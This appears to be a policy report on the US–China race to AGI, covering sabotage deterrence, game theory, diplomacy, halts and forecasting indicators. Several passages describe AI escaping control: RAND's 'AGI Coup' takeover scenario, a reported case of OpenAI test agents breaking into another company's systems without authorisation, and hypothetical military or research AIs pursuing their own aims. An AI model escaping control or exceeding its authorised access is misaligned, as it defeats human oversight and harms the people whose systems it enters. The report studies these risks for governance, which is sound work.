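I think the argument for parity is stronger while AGI is expensive to build, because two governments can then restrain most of the developers that matter. Once AGI is cheap to build, a deal between Washington and Beijing leaves out too many developers. Chip controls may extend the American lead, but Ding warns that tightening them would undermine cooperation with China, especially if monitoring built into the chips proves to be a good way to verify that both sides are keeping an agreement. If China had switched to its own chips, it would be much harder to monitor that way.

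## Could the race end in war, a halt or loss of control?

The race could also end without a winner. Pavel and colleagues' RAND scenarios include three such endings. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a war stops countries from developing AGI. In "The Corked Bottle", governments agree to hold the technology back. In "The AGI Coup", the AI escapes its makers and takes control. War could begin with covert sabotage, which both governments can already attempt. A halt would need inspections that no US–China agreement provides for. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of losing control.

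### When attacking first looks rational

A country that is falling behind might attack its rival's AI programme before the rival becomes too strong, which is called a preventive attack. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will otherwise come to dominate, *d* the harm that would do, *q* the chance that an attack prevents it, and *c* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

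*p* × *q* × *d* > *c*

Suppose leaders count domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and think it is 60% likely. If bombing a data centre has an 80% chance of preventing it, the attack avoids an expected loss of 48. A war with a nuclear power could easily bring a greater loss. Hacking a training run might bring a loss of only 5, so it would be worth trying even if domination were 30% likely and the hack had a 20% chance of working, which would avoid an expected loss of 6. A government might well try to hack a data centre in Virginia even if it would never bomb it.

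Leaders could easily misjudge these numbers. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had broken into its systems, so both sides could expect to win. A race would also encourage governments to automate military decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating even a nuclear launch, and Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

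### Sabotage as a game

Root uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain how two countries could end up sabotaging each other when both would prefer not to. The analysis starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the American one first.

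| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States scores 4 by sabotaging instead of 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States scores 1 by sabotaging instead of 0. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and score 1.

Playing the game repeatedly can solve this problem, because each country can threaten to punish the other later. If both threaten to answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage, cooperation is stable if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But Root finds that repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs all make the AGI rivalry less stable. The example suggests one reason. If sabotage could help a country get a wonder weapon first, the reward for cheating might rise from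 4 to 10. Cooperation would then need at least a 78% chance of another round, and a weapon that could end the contest makes another round less likely.

Shared dangers have the opposite effect. Suppose each country's sabotage frightens laboratories into cutting safety tests, which adds 1.5 to both countries' expected losses. A country that commits sabotage now gains 1 but loses 1.5, so both do better by cooperating. Root reaches a similar conclusion about misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

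A more pessimistic commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that governments will race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because both countries share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the benefits. On this reasoning, a country that doesn't race is certain to lose, whereas catastrophe is only possible. The argument also assumes that the defeated country would lose its sovereignty. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as James Fearon expects, coming second would be much less damaging, and racing would be harder to justify.

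### Deterring a dash for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI when the paper was published.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If one country rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. Because every country expects this, none rushes to build it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the position of the AI powers.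 They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear and build data centres away from cities.

The threat is believable because hacking is so much cheaper than war, but there are several objections to relying on it.

**The start of a dash for AGI is harder to recognize than a missile launch.** A rival could see OpenAI's automated research as the start of a dash or as ordinary product development. If the rival waits for better evidence, it may be too late to respond.

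**Sabotage may not work for long.** A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and keep copies of a finished model at several sites. The United States also has perhaps seven times as much compute as China, so China would have more to disable, and more would survive an attack.

**Good defences would weaken sabotage deterrence.** In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A country can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something, such as transparency or shared technology. Hardening or hiding facilities would make AI projects less vulnerable, and sabotage deterrence depends on that vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller nevertheless want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rapidly changing enemy weapons, so that the country can survive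 a rival's advance without having to stop it.

**Attacks can escalate.** Mueller notes that governments may struggle to tell who carried out a covert attack. A company could mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, or a government could retaliate against the wrong country. A physical attack on American or Chinese soil would risk war between nuclear powers.

Sabotage deterrence plausibly describes what frightened governments might do, but these problems make it a weak basis for stability. It would work best if each government could see what the other was building, and then they might be able to agree on limits without threatening sabotage.

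### Would a faster race be steadier?

Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments don't know what their rivals can do or intend to do. She argues that a faster, more open race would shorten that period and give governments a shared understanding of the risks. AGI might then help them predict one another's behaviour. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues that speed makes the race dangerous, because companies and countries cut corners on safety and security to keep up. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make it much easier for others to develop cyberwarfare capabilities and biological weapons.

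Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competition gives developers reasons to be secretive. Anthropic, for example, cut evidence from METR's report on its research pace. Abrupt shifts in power also make a preventive attack more tempting. Openness probably does more for stability than speed does, and governments can share information without racing.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

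RAND ran an exercise called Two Moonshots six times to see how people might advise the US president in an AGI crisis. According to Predd and colleagues, participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a threshold that it regarded as AGI and asked for government support. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

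Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. They disagreed about China. Those more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

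The exercise is useful because participants with the same information recommended very different policies. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a developer had really built AGI and whether the advantage would last. Without that ability, a president might have to rely on the word of the company asking for help.

RAND invented the crisis, so the results don't show how likely one is. They also don't show how Beijing would respond to an American programme. Six discussions are too few to estimate how often a real government would choose confrontation, and the participants did not have to live with the consequences. Their beliefs about a first-mover advantage may not have caused their choices, because people who already favour confronting China may find such an advantage easier to believe in. The hypothetical Chinese programme is also less extraordinary than it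 sounds, since the largest American technology companies will spend more than three times as much on computing clusters in 2026.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xiao and colleagues note. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (Fudan CGAIG, 2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gave a less confident view of what the new channels would achieve.

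Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a channel for reporting AI incidents and a formal AI dialogue, with another round due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts told CBS News that the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

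The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent escaped from one country's laboratory and broke into the other country's systems. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to report, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A country might also hesitate to report an accident if doing so would expose a secret project.

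In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

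Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. It is unclear whether the round of AI talks planned for November took place. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes continuing friction over AI chips and expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

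These talks are a modest start. Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange information about AI, but neither has agreed to limit how much of it they build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles.

### What a halt would require

To halt AI development, governments would first have to agree on what to stop, for example any training run above a certain amount of computing. If they banned only training, companies could still use existing AI agents to look for better methods, and progress would continue. To verify the halt, inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country had, where the chips were and what they were being used for.

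Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but smaller ones could matter too. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, drawing around 15 megawatts, could in a year do roughly six times the computing that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips drawing 100 times as much power in total have reached China despite American export controls, so chip records alone would not be enough to find smaller sites.

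Inspectors would also have to lower the limit over time. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, a developer would need only about 3,700 after three years. A halt is therefore easiest to verify while the most capable models still need enormous sites and the two countries use chips from a few manufacturers.

Checking what the chips are doing may be the hardest part politically. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI can be almost identical. Inspectors would have to closely examine commercial and military secrets, which both governments would resist. Monitoring equipment in the chips might reveal less about a customer's work, but each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

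Vaynman and Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols to make military systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to large markets. The cartel could make limits on AI weapons easier to verify, but it wouldn't stop a company from developing AGI for civilian customers.

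### Does racing make loss of control more likely?

Loss of control would be worse than an ordinary accident if people could no longer correct or switch off the AI. Testing whether a model will do what its developers intend takes time, and a race penalises developers who take that time. As AI does more of the research, people have less time to understand each model before it helps to build the next. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without authorisation, a sign that developers can't always control even today's models.

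The usual case for racing is that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so the most careful country should get there first. Whether this argument holds depends on how much caution a country gives up by racing. Suppose the risk of losing control is 5% if the United States gets there first without racing, 10% if it gets there first by racing, and 20% if China gets there first. If the United States has a 70% chance of being first without racing and a 90% chance if it races, the total risk is 9.5% without racing and 11% with it. But if its chance without racing is only 50%, the total risk of not racing rises to 12.5%, and racing is safer.

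These numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American dash could itself start a race. If China then hurried too, its own risk would rise above 20%. They want Washington to work on AI safety both alone and with other countries. The argument for racing would be stronger if China began a real dash with few precautions, or if American companies found ways to test models quickly without missing serious problems.

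Rivalry could also make a loss of control harder to reverse. A general who suspects that a military AI is pursuing its own aims might leave it running, because switching it off would give the enemy an advantage. Companies could face the same choice with AI that runs their research or their customers' power grids. An incident channel between the two governments would help only if leaders used it before they were sure what had gone wrong and trusted the other side not to exploit a shutdown.

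## Which signs would show which outcome is coming?

A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be one of the strongest signs that the United States was losing its dominance, because the American lead in models depends heavily on its lead in compute. The lag between the two countries' public models gets more attention but is harder to interpret, because companies hide their best models and train other models to do well on tests. Published forecasts don't settle the matter either, because few cover which country will lead, and those that do rely on small or unrepresentative groups of forecasters.

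### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator is observable, early, and much more likely under one outcome than under the others. Few signs have all three qualities. An announcement of AGI is easy to observe, but American companies might well make one under all three outcomes. A secret Chinese training method that needed a tenth of the usual compute would be an early sign of Chinese leadership, but outsiders might not find out. Foreign market share distinguishes the outcomes well but changes late, after customers have chosen suppliers.

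To find earlier signs, Pavel and colleagues drew on a RAND method called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, then choose signposts, events that would show an assumption is starting to fail. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, for example, the United States needs its allies' help to keep chips from its rivals. A Dutch or Japanese decision to relax controls on chipmaking equipment would be a signpost, and it could come years before any change in the balance of power. Signposts are specific to one plan, so planners in Beijing would need a different list.

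### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks continued US dominance is 60% likely, Chinese leadership 15% and a multipolar field 25% (these numbers are invented). The analyst also estimates how likely a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips is to appear by a certain date under each outcome, and then one appears.

| Outcome | Estimate before | Chance of such a model under this outcome | Product | Estimate after |
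|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued US dominance | 60% | 0.1 | 0.060 | 27% |
| Chinese leadership | 15% | 0.6 | 0.090 | 40% |
| Multipolar field | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 33% |

The products add up to 0.225, and dividing each by that total gives the new estimates. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities using new evidence. Chinese leadership becomes the most likely outcome, but its probability is only 40%. The model is six times as likely under Chinese leadership as under US dominance but only twice as likely as in a multipolar field, so it is much stronger evidence against US dominance than for Chinese leadership.

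If no such model has appeared by that date, the estimates also change. The chances of this are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 under the three outcomes, which moves the estimates to about 70%, 8% and 23%.

A company's claim to have trained such a model is weaker evidence than the model itself. Suppose that, if no such model exists, there is a 20% chance that a company will falsely claim to have one, perhaps to hide its use of smuggled Nvidia chips. The claim would then move the estimates only to about 44%, 27% and 29%, and US dominance would remain the most likely outcome. Vague claims are even weaker evidence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run some popular models, but running a finished model is much easier than training a new one.

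Analysts can also go wrong by counting the same news twice. If Chinese chip production rises, the compute ratio will probably shift in China's favor too. An analyst who treated these as independent signs, each as strong as the one in the table, would put the probability of Chinese leadership at about 65% instead of 40%.

### Ten indicators

The thresholds in this table are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Favours US dominance | Favours Chinese leadership | Favours a multipolar field | How it can mislead |
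|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lag | Grows past 12 months | Disappears, then Chinese models stay ahead | Stays under three months | Depends on the tests, release dates and hidden models |
| Chinese output of advanced chips and memory | Stays at a few per cent of American companies' output | Approaches American companies' output | Is enough to train frontier models | Factory capacity includes ordinary chips |
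| US–China compute ratio | Stays above five to one | Approaches one to one | Falls to two or three to one | Misses smuggled and rented chips |
| Export-control changes | Washington closes loopholes and allies follow | Washington or its allies loosen controls | Controls stay but leak | Rules may go unenforced, or may speed up Chinese chipmaking |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Rises fastest in American laboratories, and their models improve faster | Rises fastest in Chinese laboratories, with the same effect | Rises at a similar pace in several countries | Companies choose which tasks to count and what to publish |
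| Depth of adoption in industry | American firms reorganise around AI and output rises | Chinese firms do so first | Many countries make similar gains | Pilot projects and new phones can count as adoption |
| Foreign market share | Customers pay American companies for whole systems | Customers pay Chinese companies for whole systems | Customers use several suppliers | Downloads bring in no revenue, and Chinese models can run in American data centres |
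| Flow of researchers | The best keep moving to the United States | Chinese researchers stay or return | They spread among many countries | A few leading people can matter more than the total |
| Middle-power frontier models | None comes within a year of the best | None does, and middle powers build on Chinese AI | Several come within six months | A "national" model may be an adapted foreign one |
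| US–China agreements | China accepts limits that preserve the American lead | China wins relief from chip controls | Both accept equal limits and inspections | Leaders can announce talks without limiting anything |

Changes in export controls are usually the earliest sign, since they affect chip supplies, which affect models, which affect sales. They are also the easiest to observe, because governments publish most of their rules. But they are weak evidence by themselves, since Washington might tighten controls because it is determined to stay ahead or because China is catching up.

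Most of the familiar measures of AI leadership cover models and chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American policy debates concentrate on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure, where the United States is strong, and so overlook markets that China could win. An analyst who tracked only these areas could miss China taking the lead through AI adoption.

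Fortune (2026) reports that China leads in AI patents, publications and industrial robots, according to Stanford University's latest AI Index. These leads are poor indicators because China already held them while American companies had the best models, so they would probably continue under any of the three outcomes. A sharp rise in what the robots can do without supervision would be more informative.

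A fall in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States is an early warning, because its effect on American laboratories could take years to appear. China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports that this number has dropped by 89%, yet the United States still leads in attracting talent. Both can be true because the drop is in new arrivals, and most researchers who came earlier are still there.

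For middle powers, computing power is an earlier sign of their prospects in AI than the models they release. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. While that is true, Europe is unlikely to produce a frontier model unless somebody finds a way to train one with much less computing power.

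### Why a rival's progress is hard to see

**Companies keep models secret.** Outsiders measure the lag between public releases, which equals the true lag plus the time Chinese companies hold models back, minus the time American companies do. Suppose Chinese companies are really eight months behind and hold models back for one month, while American companies hold theirs back for four. The public lag is then five months. If American companies started holding models back for seven months, the public lag would fall to two, and China would seem to be catching up even though the true lag was still eight months.

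Countries could find it harder to track each other's progress as AI does more of the research. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see from outside. Scientific progress used to require many people, whose publications and movements gave other countries some idea of their work, but a laboratory full of AI agents would leave fewer such traces.

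**Benchmarks stop separating the best models.** On a saturated benchmark, the leading models all score close to the maximum. Rankings based on human votes have no maximum, but they can have a similar problem. Arena, for example, shows people two models' answers and asks which they prefer. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026), which describes the gap as less than 3%. That percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. With the same votes, adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6%.

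The difference of 39 points is more meaningful. On this kind of scale, it means people would prefer the American model's answers about 56% of the time. So the two models were nearly level in the conversations people bring to Arena, but many of those conversations are too easy to show which model could do a month of research. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes using a different rating, puts the gap in mid-2026 at about 450 points. On the same kind of scale, a gap that size would mean the stronger model wins 93% of comparisons. The notes are a weak source, but they illustrate how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test. They also report that both countries' models have improved at about the same rate.

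**Developers train models for the tests.** A laboratory can train its model on questions like those in a public benchmark, which raises the model's score more than it improves its performance on other work. If the best models gain two points a month on a test, a follower that gains five points from such training will look two and a half months closer to them than it is. Unpublished tests, such as CAISI's programming test, avoid this problem.

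**Reasoning models do better when they use more computing power to answer a question.** Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to know what a model can do. A rival's model might fail a test with a little computing power and pass it with a lot, so an intelligence agency testing a downloaded Chinese model could easily underestimate it by using too little.

### What governments could track instead

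OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning* lists three areas to watch for signs of which of its scenarios is coming: China's progress on compute, market share by country and region, and adoption within the United States and China. It separates market share for consumers, businesses and governments, which is useful because some customers can change suppliers much more easily than others. Leaving out model quality is sensible for a two-year forecast, though it would mean missing a sudden breakthrough in training methods.

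CNAS recommends a "technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI" along with important performance thresholds. Inputs include chips, power and data centres, which are hard to hide on a large scale. Thresholds avoid some of the problems with leaderboards because they are based on whether a model can do a particular dangerous or valuable thing. For example, a government would learn more from finding out whether any Chinese model can break into a well-defended network without human help than from seeing where a model ranks on a list.

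Pruet and colleagues observe that the abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so the group that reaches one threshold first will probably reach many others first. They also discuss "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at only a few things. If Chinese models became spiky in hacking or robotics, tests of general ability would understate the danger.

Pruet and colleagues also propose a measure called National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality over a sustained period. It combines the lag and the compute ratio in one figure. Suppose China can produce a fifth as much output as the United States at the quality of last year's models, but none at the quality of this year's best. That capacity is useful if the important work needs only last year's quality, but if it needs the best, China has no usable capacity, however many chips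 it owns.

Governments could also look for the effects of hidden AI systems. In Pavel and colleagues' scenario "The Corked Bottle", countries that suspect one another of breaking a treaty watch for unexplained scientific breakthroughs and sudden changes in growth or construction. A run of new materials or weapons designs from one institute might reveal a hidden system before any benchmark did. But such signs come late, and a country could delay them by also keeping its discoveries secret.

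### What forecasters expect

Very few published forecasts directly address which country will build AGI first or lead by a given year. The closest are an Atlantic Council survey of specialists in geopolitics and foresight from 72 countries, reported in *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), and some questions on forecasting websites. Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, has the question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). Manifold, where people bet play money, has *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, which is about economic growth.

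| Source | Question | Date and number of people | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues | Which country will be the leading power in technological innovation in 2036? | November–December 2025; 447 | United States 47%, China 44% |
| Metaculus | Who will develop the first AGI? | Opened August 2025; 61 | Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2%, Anthropic 18.2% |
| Manifold | Which country will first have annualised growth above 30%? | Undated; 25 | United States 39%, China 22% |

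The survey's percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had thought the United States had a 51% chance of leading, all of them might have chosen it. About half were American, and those from the Global South rated China's future power more highly than other respondents did. The question about leadership concerned innovation in general rather than AGI specifically. In response to a separate question, 58% expected AGI by 2036, defined as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", but that question did not cover who would build it.

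The respondents' judgement may also be unreliable. 58% expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, but two of the Atlantic Council's own economists replied that this was very likely wrong, since at 2025 growth rates China's economy would not overtake America's until 2041.

The Metaculus forecast is better for the United States. Its three favourites are all American and together have 74%. The remaining 26% covers all Chinese companies as well as other American developers, such as Meta and xAI. But the forecast is only about the first AGI, and a Chinese company could be only a few weeks behind. A 2026 list of AGI questions on Metaculus shows that 98 people had answered this one, and it includes no question about which country will be first.

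Other forecasting questions are about announcements of AGI and don't show which country is ahead. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* had a 60% chance of "yes" from three traders, but it resolves to "yes" if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so the 60% doesn't favor either one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country, which measures what officials are willing to say. The Information reports that the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket took bets on whether OpenAI would announce AGI.

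Some individuals have offered their own odds. In an older post, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, a researcher wrote that the United States was much more likely than China to create transformative AI first, and added "70%". A commenter pointed out that the wording was unclear. The figure could be the chance that the United States comes first, or the writer's confidence that it is the favourite. An unsigned commentary, written from a Chinese perspective and posted with OpenAI's scenarios, gives 40% to the two scenarios in which the United States wins and 60% to the two in which China wins. It does not explain its method, and it then predicts a "differentiated duopoly", which fits none of the four scenarios well.

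People have also forecast some of the indicators. The Metaculus page for a question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) listed a forecast from 60 people that the United States would have 64.5% of the world's AI computing performance at the start of 2028. That would be down from about three-quarters in May 2025 but still a large lead. Another forecast there, from 14 people, was that American private investment in AI would fall to 3.9 times China's in 2026. By April, The Next Web was reporting a ratio of 23, so it is easy to be badly wrong about even the simpler indicators.

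Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may be more useful than these, since the date affects who is likely to lead. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), argues that the United States is the favourite if AI starts to improve itself rapidly in the next few years, while chips are still the main constraint. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if this happens in the 2030s, with its own chips and plenty of energy. It also argues that strict American controls on chipmaking equipment and components could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s.

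Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. On the 2026 Metaculus list, the median forecast from about 1,900 people is that the first general AI system will arrive in November 2030. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported medians of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, assuming AGI comes this century. It defines AGI much more strictly, requiring among other things that the AI cost no more than five times as much as human labour. By the AI Futures Project's reasoning, AGI in 2030 would give the United States a good chance of leading, while AGI around 2050 would give China decades to build its own chip industry.

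A better question would name a country, a date and a test. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that a company based in China will have the highest score on Epoch's index on 1 January 2030. That would cover only the frontier route, so they would need a second question for the adoption route, perhaps whether Chinese companies will earn more than American ones from AI services sold abroad. Metaculus has listed a question close to the one needed for the frontier route, about how many months ahead of the rest of the world the United States will be on certain benchmarks.
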